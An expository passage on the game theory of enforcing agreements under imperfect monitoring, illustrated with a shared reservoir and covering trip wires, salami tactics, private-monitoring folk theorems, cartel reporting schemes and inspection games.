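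One version of the test limits the probability of ever punishing an innocent player, over the whole infinite game, to a chosen level γ. A player whose target payoff is v then gets at least (1 − γ)v, so false alarms cost little. The price is slower detection. If τ is the longest average time needed to catch a significant deviation, the patience condition is

δ^τ ≥ (m − (1 − γ)v) / (m − d).

With the reservoir's payoffs for a 57.5/42.5 split and γ = 0.05, the users need a discount factor of about 0.56 if τ is one season and about 0.94 if it is ten.

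The guarantee is weaker than that of an ordinary equilibrium because players can still gain slightly by deviating, and it covers only those who deviate in the same way throughout. A player could follow the plan for years and then exploit the good record. Capitaine and colleagues therefore offer another version, which tests separate blocks of rounds. Except after rare histories, it also limits players to a small gain from deviations that change over time. But false alarms can add up over the blocks, so this version no longer limits the chance of ever punishing an innocent player.

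Both versions rely on the players knowing who took each action. With only the shared gauge, A and B might conclude from years of low readings that somebody was grabbing, without being able to tell which of them it was.

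## Can overreaching be deterred when claims are seen only imperfectly?

If A is the only user who can overreach, B knows whom to blame for a low gauge reading, but not how much A took or whether the loss is worth a fight. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023) models a claimant who takes some amount and a responder who sees a noisy signal of it, then either accepts the loss or starts a costly conflict. For example, a regulator may have to decide whether to shut a factory without knowing how much it will pollute, or a government may not know whether a rival's new installation on a disputed island is civilian or military.

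In the reservoir, suppose A sets its sluice for the whole season, and B then reads a gauge that gives a noisy estimate of A's draw. If B accepts, A keeps what it drew and B gets the rest of the 100 units. If B fights, each gets 25, however little A drew. (In the earlier table, B could profit by grabbing from a user who had kept to its share. Here it can't.)

The users gain 50 units between them by not fighting, and these units are the pie. A takes the whole pie by drawing 75 units, because B then gets only the 25 it could have had from a fight. A can also take more than the pie by drawing up to 90 units, which leaves B with 10. If B could see the draw exactly, A would draw 75 and B would accept.

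### Why A takes the whole pie and B still fights

Noise doesn't change how much A draws, but it means that B must sometimes fight. Wolitzky's proof begins by supposing that B always accepts. A would then draw 90, and B would do better by fighting, so B can't always accept in equilibrium. The proof assumes full support, meaning that every reading is possible whatever A draws, so no reading can prove a violation to B.

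The next step is to show that A's draw must be predictable. If A randomised, a higher reading would suggest a larger draw, so B would accept readings up to some cutoff and fight above it. But under a standard condition on the noise, called log-concavity, A has only one best draw against a given cutoff, so A has no reason to randomise.

B can therefore work out A's draw before it looks at the gauge. If the draw were below 75, B would blame any high reading on noise and accept every time, which the first step ruled out. If it were above 75, B would always fight. So A must draw exactly 75 in any equilibrium where B sometimes accepts.

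At 75, B gets 25 units whether it accepts or fights, so it is willing to do either. If B fights after high readings and accepts otherwise, A has a reason not to draw more than 75. B then fights even though it knows the high reading was only noise, as firms do in Green and Porter's price wars.

To find out how often they fight, let x be A's claim as a fraction of the pie and F(c | x) the probability that the reading is no higher than B's cutoff c. A's expected gain is x F(c | x). For x = 1 to be A's best choice, the benefit of claiming slightly more must equal the cost of the extra risk, which gives

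F(c | 1) + Fₓ(c | 1) = 0,

where Fₓ is the rate at which the probability of acceptance changes as x rises. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation θ, this becomes

φ(z) / Φ(z) = θ, with z = (c − 1) / θ,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Φ(z) is the agreement rate.

| Standard deviation, as a share of the pie | In units of water | B accepts readings up to | Agreement rate | A's average payoff |
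|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 83 | 95% | 73 |
| 0.25 | 12.5 | 89 | 87% | 68 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 88 | 70% | 60 |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 38% | 44 |

Wolitzky's published text gives the 70% figure for a variance of 0.5, but his condition gives about 56% at that variance. The condition gives 70% when the standard deviation is 0.5, which is a variance of 0.25.

B averages 25 units in every row, so the whole loss from the noise falls on A. When the standard deviation is 25 units, A averages about 60, the same as in a peaceful 60/40 split, but B gets 25 instead of 40. A would like to draw a little less and be sure of avoiding a fight, but B can't see that A has drawn less. If A draws 74 units instead of 75, it gives up a unit that it had a 70% chance of keeping, an average loss of 0.7 units. The chance that B accepts rises by only 1.4 percentage points, which gains A about the same amount.

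None of Fearon's explanations for war seems to apply here, as Wolitzky points out. The users know each other's payoffs, can divide the water however they like, and face no shift in power. If B had a private well that A didn't know about, they would also fight sometimes, but B would average more than its conflict payoff. A could also learn from B's refusals and lower its demands, so such disagreements may not last. But when the noise is new each season, A learns nothing useful from past refusals.

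The model also has equilibria in which A always draws 90 and B fights whatever the gauge reads, since neither would gain by changing only its own behaviour. If the gauge is too uninformative, no other kind of equilibrium exists, though normally distributed noise always allows some agreement. Other equilibria have less agreement than the table shows. Wolitzky prefers the one with the most agreement, partly because it approaches the outcome under perfect observation as the noise disappears.

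He also argues that the signal itself often matters a little to the responder. For example, the pollution a regulator measures in a factory's first month itself does some harm. With that small change, the model has a single equilibrium, which approaches the one in the table as the signal's own importance shrinks to zero. But he concedes that other small changes give different results. If an unrelated shock affects how much B likes accepting, then in the only equilibrium without randomising, A draws as much as it can and B accepts only when the shock is large enough.

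### Talk, payments and limits on the claim

Suppose A can send B a message after setting its sluice. If the message "I drew only 70" made B more willing to accept high readings, A would also send it after drawing 75 or 90, so B would learn nothing from it. Wolitzky proves that adding cheap talk, meaning messages a party can send freely whether or not they are true, leaves his results unchanged. He leaves more credible kinds of communication to later research.

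Visible payments can help if they are large enough. Suppose A draws 90 units, the most it can take, and openly pays B compensation worth 15. B then has the equivalent of 25 units, so it can ignore the gauge and always accept. If A can pay at most 10, it can still leave B with the equivalent of only 20, and the risk of conflict returns. In general, A must be able to visibly give at least as much as the amount by which its secret take can exceed the pie.

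A pipe that stopped A from drawing more than 75 units would also end the fighting, since the argument depends on A's ability to take more than the pie. B would still gain nothing from the agreement.

The same problem arises with contracts whose meaning is uncertain. One party drafts a contract, the other reads it, and a court may later interpret it differently from either of them. If the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the court's, Wolitzky's results still apply, and the reader must sometimes refuse to sign.

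A seller who posts a visible price but chooses a product's quality in secret is in a similar position. In equilibrium, the product is worth exactly its price to the buyer, who sometimes declines to buy. Making quality easier to see increases sales but can also lower quality. A seller may set a high price because it makes losing a sale more costly, which gives the seller a stronger reason to provide high quality.

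### Trip wires

B gets nothing from a single season's agreement, so it must rely on what it can do in later seasons. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* describes how a small force can deter a much stronger opponent by making a larger response hard to avoid. About 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but the United States could hardly have ignored their deaths. Strategists called such a force a "trip wire" or a "plate glass window".

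Wolitzky formalizes this idea for repeated claims. Both sides see the signal and agree on a threshold. If the signal crosses it, the responder must fight that season, and a public lottery may then end the agreement for good. If the responder doesn't fight, the agreement certainly ends.

Say A and B want to keep the 60/40 split, both can read the gauge, and its noise has a standard deviation of 5 units. They set the threshold for a fight at a reading of 70. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lottery must have about a 19% chance of ending the agreement after each fight. If A draws more than 60, the higher risk of a fight and a permanent breakdown then cancels its gain. If A draws less, the water it gives up is worth more than the added safety.

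B also needs a reason to respond. When a reading crosses the line, B knows A drew only 60, and it would rather take its 40 units than fight and get 25. But if B overlooked the reading, it would keep 15 more units now and lose the whole agreement later, so it fights. False alarms occur in about 2.3% of seasons. On average, A gets 57.9 units and B gets 39.1.

If the parties are patient enough, trip wires of this kind can bring their average payoffs as close as they like to any division of the pie. The result also requires unbounded informativeness, meaning that high enough readings give arbitrarily strong evidence of overreaching. Normally distributed noise meets this requirement. Wolitzky thinks that more complicated strategies might work under a weaker requirement, as in other folk theorems with public signals, but knows of no existing theorem that formally covers his game.

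B could try to deter A by refusing bad claims within the season, without risking a permanent breakdown. This works poorly when A's share is small, because A then loses little when B refuses. To hold A to 40 units with the same gauge, B would have to fight in about 19% of seasons. Ending the agreement would hurt A more, because A would lose its gains in every later season.

Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, thinks of a trip wire in terms of probabilities, rather than as something that either works or fails. In the reservoir example, even a 19% chance of a permanent breakdown is enough to deter A from overreaching when A cares about the future.

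### When only the victim sees the evidence

The trip wire stops working if only B can see the gauge. When a reading crosses the line, B would rather accept its 40 units than fight, and A can't tell that B has ignored the reading. B can therefore accept every time without consequences. A expects this and draws more than 60.

The users might try to make B willing to fight by giving it a better deal in later seasons after each fight. But B would face the same temptation in those seasons. Wolitzky shows that whenever B sometimes accepts, accepting must give it no more than fighting, counting both present and future seasons. B could therefore do just as well by fighting every season, so it averages 25 units. In each season, either B always fights or A takes exactly the whole pie.

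This result covers public strategies, in which both sides act on events they both saw, such as past fights. B may also use its reading from the current season, but not earlier ones. The result still holds if A gets its own noisy evidence of what B saw, because A doesn't use that evidence under a public strategy.

Patience can make fights rarer, even though it can't help B. If the noise has a standard deviation of 12.5 units and both discount factors are 0.9, B can limit its fights to readings above 100, provided each fight ends the agreement with a probability of about 44%. While the agreement lasts, B fights in about 2% of seasons, compared with 13% in the one-season game. A's average rises from about 68 units to 70, and B's remains at 25.

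A party that wants to deter overreaching can therefore benefit from committing to publish its evidence. If the gauge's noise has a standard deviation of 5 units, publishing the readings would raise B's average from 25 units to about 39. A would lose, so B can't expect A's help with the gauge.

B has to make the commitment before the reading arrives, because B would rather hide a bad reading than have to fight. Wolitzky applies this to cyberattacks, which firms and governments often keep secret to avoid the question of how to respond. More openness could make attacks easier to deter.

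He doesn't claim that deterrence with private evidence is impossible under every strategy. For example, A might take half the pie in odd-numbered seasons, and B would always accept. In even-numbered seasons, A would take all of it, and B would be more likely to fight if the previous season's reading had been high. B could follow this plan because it doesn't care whether it fights in even-numbered seasons. But the plan fails if the reading matters even slightly to B, since B then has its own preference about when to fight.

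Wolitzky leaves open whether there are more robust plans in which A randomises and then bases later claims on choices that only A knows about. He also leaves open whether real conflicts are more common where claims are harder to observe.

### Taking a little at a time

A claimant may try to avoid a trip wire by advancing in small steps. Schelling compares this to a child told to stay out of the water who first puts its feet in, then stands up, then wades, and is soon swimming out of sight. An intruder can likewise cross a border slightly, call it an accident if anyone objects, and go further if nobody does.

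This is known as salami tactics, a term that *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces at least as far back as Mátyás Rákosi, a Hungarian Communist leader of the late 1940s. He boasted that he got his rivals to cut off parts of their own party like slices of salami. The article defines the tactic as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis, changes that one side makes without the other's prior consent and that the other must then decide whether to reverse. It cites a study by Dan Altman, which found that since the First World War, states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory this way as by threats.

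In the article's model, a rival accepts a fait accompli if retaliating would harm it more than the present and future losses it could expect to prevent. Suppose B loses 3 units with each slice A takes and would lose 10 in a fight that would surely stop A. B fights only if it expects to lose at least four slices otherwise.

A therefore has a reason to convince B that each slice is the last. *Salami Tactics* also predicts that the tactic will appeal more when the change is easy to make and hard to reverse, when retaliating would hurt B, and when further gains are likely. In that paper, B can see what has happened but is unsure what A will do next, whereas Wolitzky's responder is unsure about the size of the claim itself.

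One of Schelling's remedies is a reputation for reacting unpredictably to small violations, like a booby trap placed at random. The reservoir's lottery is similar, except that the users agree on the odds beforehand.

Wolitzky studies salami tactics by assuming that claims can never shrink, that a fight never ends once it starts, or both. The possible payoffs are unchanged, but if fighting is permanent, the trip wire must change slightly so that B accepts the current claim even after a bad reading, and the lottery determines whether permanent conflict begins next season. With a standard deviation of 5 units and the line at 70, the lottery has to start a conflict about 31% of the time, and average payoffs are still about 57.9 and 39.1.

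This agreement lasts 140 seasons on average, with a 49% chance of surviving 100 seasons and a 3% chance of surviving 500. When fighting is irreversible, the probability that conflict has begun approaches 1 over time in every equilibrium, whether the signals are public or private.

To see why, suppose peace had some chance of lasting forever. The risk of a fight would then eventually become tiny. Because any reading is possible whatever A draws, B would rarely fight even if A started drawing 90 units every season. A could then expect to take more than the whole pie for a long time, while B got less than it could secure by fighting. B wouldn't accept that, so the risk of a fight can never disappear. The users can still do well on average, because they give little weight to a breakdown many seasons away.

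### When both sides make claims

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, two parties take turns proposing a division until one of them accepts, and delay makes any deal worth less. Wolitzky adds noise to how each party sees the other's demands. He finds that a party does better when the other side sees its demands clearly and when the party itself sees the other side's demands poorly.

The table applies his equations to a pie of 100 units, with normally distributed noise and a discount factor of 0.9. A makes the first demand, and neither side gets anything without a deal.

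| Standard deviation of the noise | A demands | B accepts A's demand | B demands | A accepts B's demand | Average payoffs (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units for both sides' demands | 54 | 77% | 54 | 77% | 51 / 46 |
| 5 units for A's demands, 20 for B's | 92 | 86% | 20 | 13% | 89 / 8 |

When B's demands are hard to see, A has to refuse most of them, or B would ask for more. B therefore gains little by refusing A's offer and making a demand of its own, so it settles for less. A loses little by refusing because its next demand will probably succeed. Wolitzky suggests that a firm could benefit from having skilled lawyers to write its offers and a chief executive who is too busy to study the replies.

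Taking turns making offers can also make each demand less likely to succeed. A party whose demand fails can still reach a deal later, so it loses less from a refusal than it would with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The other side therefore has to refuse more often to discourage overreaching. When the standard deviation equals the whole pie, the chance of agreement is 38% with a single offer but less than 10% per offer with alternating ones.

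These results apply to equilibria in which each party makes the same demand and uses the same cutoff every time. If several such equilibria exist, the effects of clearer and noisier demands hold for each party's best and worst equilibria. When the parties can change their behaviour after a refusal and the noise is small, there are other equilibria in which either party can get nearly the whole pie.

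## Can honest reports be had when each side knows only its own actions?

When only B could read the gauge, B had no reason to act on a bad reading, because A couldn't tell that B had ignored it. A similar problem arises when both users can grab and each has evidence that the other can't see. Suppose A and B have agreed on the 60/40 split, and each has a meter near the other's outlet. A meter gives a bad reading 5% of the time if the other user kept to its share and 95% of the time if that user grabbed. Only the meter's owner sees the reading, and the users learn nothing else about each other's draws.

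### A bad reading that only one side has seen

Suppose two users, A and B, each plan to keep to their share until their own meter gives a bad reading, and to take more than their share from then on. B gets a bad reading in the first season. B knows that A planned to keep to its share that season, so it treats the reading as a false alarm. It also expects A to keep to its share next season, because A probably got no bad reading.

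If B carries on too, it can expect about 40 units a season. If B grabs, it gets 60 units once, but A will almost certainly notice, and both will then get 25 a season. At a discount factor of 0.9, that averages 28.5 units a season, so B ignores the reading. A can predict this, so A can grab in the first season and go unpunished.

With a shared gauge, B would act differently. A would have seen the same bad reading and be about to grab, so B would have to choose between 10 units and 25.

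Hitoshi Matsushima proved a general result of this kind in 1991. He assumed that the players' signals are independent, that nobody randomises, and that players ignore past observations that no longer help them predict what the other will do. Under these assumptions, the players can only repeat a one-period equilibrium, which in the reservoir means 25 units each.

Tadashi Sekiguchi found a solution in 1997 by letting the players randomise at the start. Suppose B follows the trigger plan with probability 0.9 and otherwise starts grabbing in the first season. If A then gets a bad reading in that season, there is a 68% chance that B grabbed, so A can't dismiss the reading as noise. A can't dismiss later bad readings either. After a run of good seasons, a bad reading is about equally likely to mean that A's meter was wrong or that B's meter was wrong the season before and caused B to start grabbing.

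The players must value the agreement, but not be so patient that they always give each other the benefit of the doubt. Very patient players can get around this by treating every tenth season, for example, as part of a separate agreement, since a punishment ten seasons away counts for less. In *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, Sekiguchi (2000) describes the 1997 result as the first to show that efficient cooperation is possible with private monitoring.

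### Keeping the other side indifferent

In Sekiguchi's plan, A still has to work out what B probably saw. Ely and Välimäki (1999) removed this problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma with strategies that leave the other player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever has happened so far.

In the reservoir, B could do this by keeping to its share at first, then starting to grab with a probability of 11% after a bad reading. Once it is grabbing, it goes back to its share with a probability of about 2% after each good reading. A uses the same kind of plan, with probabilities of 19% and 14%.

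At a discount factor of 0.9, these probabilities exactly cancel each user's temptation. While B is keeping to its share, A can gain 30 units by grabbing. But grabbing raises the chance that B will start a punishment by about 10 percentage points, and A would lose the equivalent of about 298 units today if B did, so A's expected loss is also 30. While B is punishing, A loses 5 units by keeping to its share but gains just as much from the better chance of being forgiven. A doesn't need to guess what B's meter showed, because A's best choice doesn't depend on it.

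On average, A gets 58.3 units and B gets 38.9. The more accurate the meters, the closer these averages come to 60 and 40. Ely and Välimäki proved that if players are patient and their private signals are accurate enough, they can get any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff that others can force on it, even if the signals are independent.

The plan depends on accurate meters. If they gave bad readings after 10% of honest seasons and only 50% of grabs, the plan would fail, because to keep B indifferent during a punishment, A would have to forgive so generously that B would be better off being punished.

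Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) named these equilibria in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* and worked out which payoffs they can support. In most games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma, these equilibria can't support all the payoffs in a folk theorem, even as the noise vanishes.

These equilibria are also fragile, because a user who is indifferent between keeping and grabbing has no positive reason to keep. Heller shows in *Instability of belief-free equilibria* that small changes in how opponents behave can undo them, and that essentially none is evolutionarily stable. The 11% in the example is also right for only one discount factor, so the plan isn't what Cavounidis and colleagues call a Blackwell equilibrium.

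Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved that the folk theorem holds for almost all two-player games if each player's signal can take enough different values. The players don't need to talk or draw lots in public. The theorem shows that suitable strategies exist, but not that two water users would find them.

### Reports, and who receives the fine

A simpler remedy is for the users to tell each other what their meters show, so that both can respond to the same information. But they have to want to report honestly. If A paid B a fine whenever B reported a bad reading, B would report one every season.

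Adding a third user, C, to the agreement would solve this. A's fine could go to C, so B would gain nothing by lying. No water would be wasted, since the fine only moves it from one user to another.

With two users, A could give the fined water to an outsider or pour it away. B would again have no reason to lie, but the users would lose that water. To deter a gain of 30 units, the fine has to be about 33 units. A would owe it in 5% of honest seasons, losing 1.7 units a season on average.

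The users can reduce this loss by reporting less often. Suppose B reports every two seasons, and A pays a fine only if both readings were bad. A single grab then leads to a fine only if the other season's reading is also bad, so the fine has to rise to about 667 units to deter it. But two false alarms in a row are rare, so A's average loss falls to 0.8 units a season. B must keep the first reading to itself, because if A learned that it was good, A could grab safely in the second season. A must also be patient enough to accept a fine equal to 19 seasons of its gain from the agreement.

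Two papers from 1998 turned these ideas into folk theorems for players who can talk. Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima relied mainly on payments between players, while Olivier Compte mainly used delayed reports. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) applies Kandori and Matsushima's theorem to firms that have promised to share security information and can judge only privately whether the others are keeping that promise. Sugaya's *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2012) shows that with cheap talk, individual full rank is enough to support payoffs better than those of a one-period equilibrium.

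In larger groups, the players who see a violation may be unable to tell everyone who needs to respond. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who see only their neighbours' actions and can message only their neighbours. Suppose four farmers live along a canal. If the farmer at one end takes more than the agreed share of water, only the next farmer sees it, and the other two have to rely on the witness's word. The witness may keep quiet, or may accuse an innocent neighbour to collect the reward for carrying out a punishment. If the canal runs in a ring, news can travel in both directions and no single farmer controls both routes.

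Benso proves that a folk theorem holds if and only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed. To make this work, the players attach a new random number to every message. A player who catches a neighbour lying can pass on the number from the false message as proof of having received it. The players also distrust anyone who reports a violation before news of it could have reached that person. In a ring of six, they pass messages for 27 rounds before punishing anyone.

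### Lysine, citric acid and steel

Cartels provide the best-documented cases of such reporting. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes markets in which each producer negotiated privately with industrial buyers, so its rivals didn't know its prices or sales.

The lysine cartel had five members and ran until mid-1995. Its 1992 allocation gave Ajinomoto 73,500 tons worldwide, ADM 48,000, Kyowa 37,000, Sewon 20,500 and Cheil 6,000. Every month, each company phoned or mailed its sales figures to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, who compiled a "scorecard" for the cartel's quarterly meetings. The scorecards showed which companies were over quota and so had to buy from the others.

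Harrington (2006), in *How Do Cartels Operate?*, writes that the cartel had no working agreement on quotas until late 1993. An earlier agreement on prices alone had raised the price to $0.98 a pound, but by March 1993 it had fallen to $0.68. With quotas, each company could worry less about its rivals' prices. At a meeting in March 1994, Terrance Wilson of ADM said that if he was sure of selling 67,000 tons by the end of the year, he didn't care what price the others charged. ADM reported 68,334 tons for that year.

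Some of the figures were false. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, about 5% of its 1992 quota. An internal memo included the instruction "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." Cheil told the European Commission that it had always reported lower sales to the other members than it actually made. The members still treated the reports as broadly reliable, and in January 1995 they were pleased at how closely sales matched the quotas.

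The citric acid cartel set its quotas as market shares, based on the previous three years' sales. Haarmann & Reimer had 32%, ADM 26.3%, Jungbunzlauer 23%, Hoffmann-La Roche 13.7% and Cerestar 5%. The companies reported their sales by the seventh of each month, Hoffmann-La Roche circulated the figures by telephone, and Swiss auditors checked them. A company that exceeded its share one year had to buy from the others the next.

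By November 1991, Haarmann & Reimer had sold so much that it was obliged to buy 7,000 tons from ADM, but it was reluctant to do so. The cartel's chairman, from Hoffmann-La Roche, warned that a refusal would destroy the trust the cartel depended on. Haarmann & Reimer eventually made the purchase.

The members preferred to avoid such debts, so if the monthly figures showed that one company was ahead of its quota, it was expected to slow its sales and let the others catch up. Harrington and Montero (2014), in *Cartel Sales Dynamics when Monitoring for Compliance is More Frequent than Punishment*, note that the citric acid cartel enforced its quotas only once a year. They say the lysine cartel did so every quarter, although Mimoto testified about an end-of-year settlement.

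A quota in tons and a quota in market share lead to different results when demand changes. Solvay, a producer of soda ash, had guaranteed its rival CFK sales of 179,000 tons a year in Germany. When the market grew by 8.3%, CFK asked for 194,000 tons, almost exactly 8.3% more. Solvay offered 190,000. CFK evidently thought Solvay had promised it a proportion of the market, but the guarantee was written in tons.

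The International Steel Agreement of 1926 tied cash payments to production quotas. Germany's share of production was 40.45%, France's was 31.89%, and Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar had smaller shares. A country paid $4 into a common fund for every ton it produced above its quota and received $2 for every ton below it. If Germany overproduced by 10,000 tons and France fell short by the same amount, Germany would pay $40,000, France would receive $20,000, and the rest would stay in the fund. The contract had no provision for a country that refused to pay.

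A forced purchase works like a fine if the buyer pays more than it would have spent making the product itself. It also attracts less suspicion than a cash payment, because companies in these industries often bought from each other for ordinary reasons. Nobody has documented the prices of these purchases, so the size of the fines is unknown.

### Paying for every pound reported

The firms could cheat by undercutting the agreed price and then underreporting their sales. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) dealt with the undercutting by assuming that everyone can see sales but not prices.

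They found that firms can't sustain any collusion by threatening a punishment that falls equally on all of them. Suppose two firms plan a price war whenever either one gets more than 70% of the market. If one firm cuts its price slightly, it becomes more likely to exceed 70% and its rival becomes less likely to. These effects cancel out, so the cut doesn't change the risk of a price war and the threat doesn't deter it. This result is exact when total demand doesn't depend on price and nearly exact when it depends on price very little. Payments from firms that sell too much to firms that sell too little do deter price cuts.

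The 2011 paper adds the problem of honest reporting. Suppose five identical firms can make lysine for $0.60 a pound and would sell it for $0.70 if they competed, but they want to charge $1.00. After each month, every firm pays z dollars for each pound it reports having sold, and the other four split the money equally.

When a firm takes a sale from a rival, it pays z. It also loses the quarter of z that it would have received if the rival had made the sale. In general, with n firms, each sale costs a firm an extra

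z + z/(n − 1) = nz/(n − 1).

If z is 24 cents, the extra cost is 30 cents. Each firm then behaves as if its costs were 90 cents, adds its usual 10-cent markup and charges $1.00. It has no reason to undercut the others. A firm that sells a fifth of the total pays as much as it receives, so only firms with above-average sales pay more than they receive.

But a firm can save 24 cents for every pound it leaves out of its report. To deter this, the firms draw lots each month to decide whether the cartel ends, and the probability is higher when total reported sales are lower. Let μ be average demand, M its maximum, and b the amount by which each missing pound raises the probability that the cartel ends. The firms always continue if reported sales equal M. If L is what a firm would lose from the end of the cartel and δ is its discount factor, it reports honestly when

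δbL ≥ z.

Raising b makes the threat stronger, but it also brings the cartel to an early end in months when demand is genuinely weak. If g is the rise in price, each firm gains gμ/n a month while the cartel lasts, so

L = (gμ/n) / (1 − δ + δb(M − μ)).

Putting this into the first condition gives

δb[gμ/n − z(M − μ)] ≥ (1 − δ)z.

Patient firms can satisfy this only if the expression in square brackets is positive. Since g equals nz/(n − 1), that means

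μ/(M − μ) > n − 1.

The payment z cancels out. A higher cartel price makes the agreement more valuable, but it also requires a larger payment per pound, which raises the temptation to lie in the same proportion.

If every level of demand between a minimum and a maximum is equally likely, the condition requires that, with n firms, the maximum be less than n/(n − 2) times the minimum. This ratio is 5/3 for five firms and 3 for three. With two firms, any minimum above zero meets the condition. Harrington and Skrzypacz think most cartels would meet it, because only unexpected changes in demand count and commodity markets have few of them.

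If demand varies between 80 and 120 million pounds a month and the monthly discount factor is 0.99, each million pounds missing from the reports has to raise the probability that the cartel ends by about 0.2 percentage points. A firm that hides a million pounds saves $240,000, but the added risk of losing about $120 million in future profit costs it the same amount on average.

A firm could also overreport, paying more to make the end of the cartel less likely. The plan deters this by making the cartel more likely to end when reported sales exceed the highest possible demand. Companies can also check for overreporting by asking for invoices. Underreporting is the harder problem because no invoice can prove that a sale didn't take place.

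### What honesty costs the firms

In equilibrium every report is true, yet the cartel still risks ending whenever demand falls short of its maximum. Even with the mildest lottery that works, the firms lose a fraction of their gain from collusion equal to

(n − 1)(M − μ)/μ.

In the example, each firm would gain $6 million a month if the cartel were sure to continue, but the risk of collapse reduces this to the equivalent of $1.2 million, a loss of 80%. The table shows the loss for other ranges of demand and numbers of firms, with average demand always at 100.

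| Range of demand | Two firms | Three firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 105 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 90 to 110 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 80 to 120 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 75 to 125 | 25% | 50% | 100% |

As with the shared gauge, patience doesn't reduce these losses.

The loss occurs because the firms don't know total demand. If they did, they could add up the reports and see at once that someone had lied, even without knowing who. They could then threaten to end the cartel after any mismatch and never have to carry out the threat. The sorbates cartel had a partial check of this kind, because official Japanese export statistics showed that its Japanese members were selling more than they reported.

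Other schemes may waste less. Harrington and Skrzypacz give an example with two firms in which demand is quite likely to be at its minimum. Each firm has a quota of half that minimum, and a firm that reports less receives a payment from the other. The firms end the cartel only if total reports fall below the minimum, which can't happen when both are honest. Harrington and Skrzypacz calculate that less frequent reports also loosen the demand condition. They conjecture that any workable scheme must make firms pay according to their reported sales and punish reports whose total is too low.

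The evidence from real cartels supports the payments better than the lottery. Companies paid for exceeding their quotas, and some threatened price wars, but Harrington and Skrzypacz found little evidence that cartel members discussed when the agreement would end. Harrington warns that the records are biased, because they cover only cartels that authorities discovered and prosecuted, and mostly give the prosecutors' side.

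The model's firms are identical, but quotas in the citric acid cartel ranged from 5% to 32%. The model also leaves out auditors, whose evidence could reduce the temptation to underreport even if companies hid some sales from them. It has no producers outside the cartel, either. From 1992 to 1994, Chinese competition cut the citric acid cartel's share of world output from 70% to 52%. Members accused each other of cheating, Jungbunzlauer above all, and the cartel ended in May 1995. A rule that treats low total sales as a sign of lying would have made this worse, since honest members were losing sales to companies outside the cartel.

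## How much verification is enough, and can there be too much?

Parties who can't trust each other's reports can send inspectors instead. Suppose A and B have agreed on the 60/40 split, and A gains G = 30 units from a grab that B doesn't detect. If B detects the grab, A gains nothing and pays a fine of L = 60 units, a whole season's share. With a detection probability of p, A expects (1 − p)G − pL from cheating, so cheating doesn't pay if

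p ≥ G / (G + L).

Here the threshold is 30/90, or one-third. B can miss two grabs out of three and still deter A.

### How many sites to inspect

Suppose A could hide an illegal pump at any of 100 sites, and B's inspectors always find a pump if they visit the right one. If A needs only one pump, n random inspections find it with probability n/100, so B needs 34. If A needs five pumps to gain the same 30 units, B needs only 8. The inspectors miss all five only if every pump is at one of the 92 sites they skip, which has a probability of

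(92 × 91 × 90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.653.

The chance of finding at least one pump is therefore 34.7%, just above the threshold. With seven inspections it would be 31%.

The required number also depends on how much the hidden pumps are worth to A.

| Pumps A hides | A's gain if B finds none | Detection rate needed | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9% | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 33% | 34 |
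| 5 | 30 | 33% | 8 |
| 5 | 150 | 71% | 22 |

A single small violation is hard to find, but it is easy to deter if the fine stays at 60 units. B needs the most inspections when one hidden pump can bring a large gain.

Real inspectors also overlook things. If they miss a pump at one site in five, B needs 42 inspections instead of 34. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers how an agency such as the International Atomic Energy Agency should divide imperfect inspections between two states. It recommends splitting the time between both states if inspectors find most of what there is to find in the first days, and concentrating on one state chosen at random if they find little until they have spent a long time in a state.

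None of this works unless somebody imposes the loss. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a state that expects its gains to outweigh the consequences. He noted that some military measures only restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, while others go further. If B responded to a grab only by taking the water back, L would be zero, and A would be tempted unless detection was certain.

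B may also detect a violation and do nothing. If B acts on only half the grabs it detects, it has to detect two-thirds of all grabs to deter A. If it acts on fewer than a third, even perfect detection won't deter A. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, claims that the US government is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, better inspections would do little to deter violations until the government became more willing to act on them.

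### Why inspectors randomise and announce their plans

Suppose an inspection costs B 2 units and always detects a grab. A grab costs B 30 units if B doesn't inspect and 10 if it does. If B inspected every season, A would comply, and B could save money by skipping inspections. But if B never inspected, A would grab. In equilibrium, both must act unpredictably. B inspects in a third of seasons, which makes A indifferent between grabbing and complying. A grabs in 10% of seasons, which makes inspecting just worth its cost. B loses 3 units a season on average.

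B can do better by publicly committing to inspect slightly more than a third of seasons, without saying which. A then complies, and B loses only about 0.7 units a season, all from inspecting. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership, an idea that Michael Maschler introduced to inspection games in 1966. B has to commit because, once A is complying, each inspection seems to waste 2 units.

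If inspectors sometimes raise false alarms, A risks the fine even when it complies. With a 5% false alarm rate, the detection rate needed to deter A rises from 33% to 37%. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study announced inspections with false alarms and find that the inspected side still complies under reasonable assumptions.

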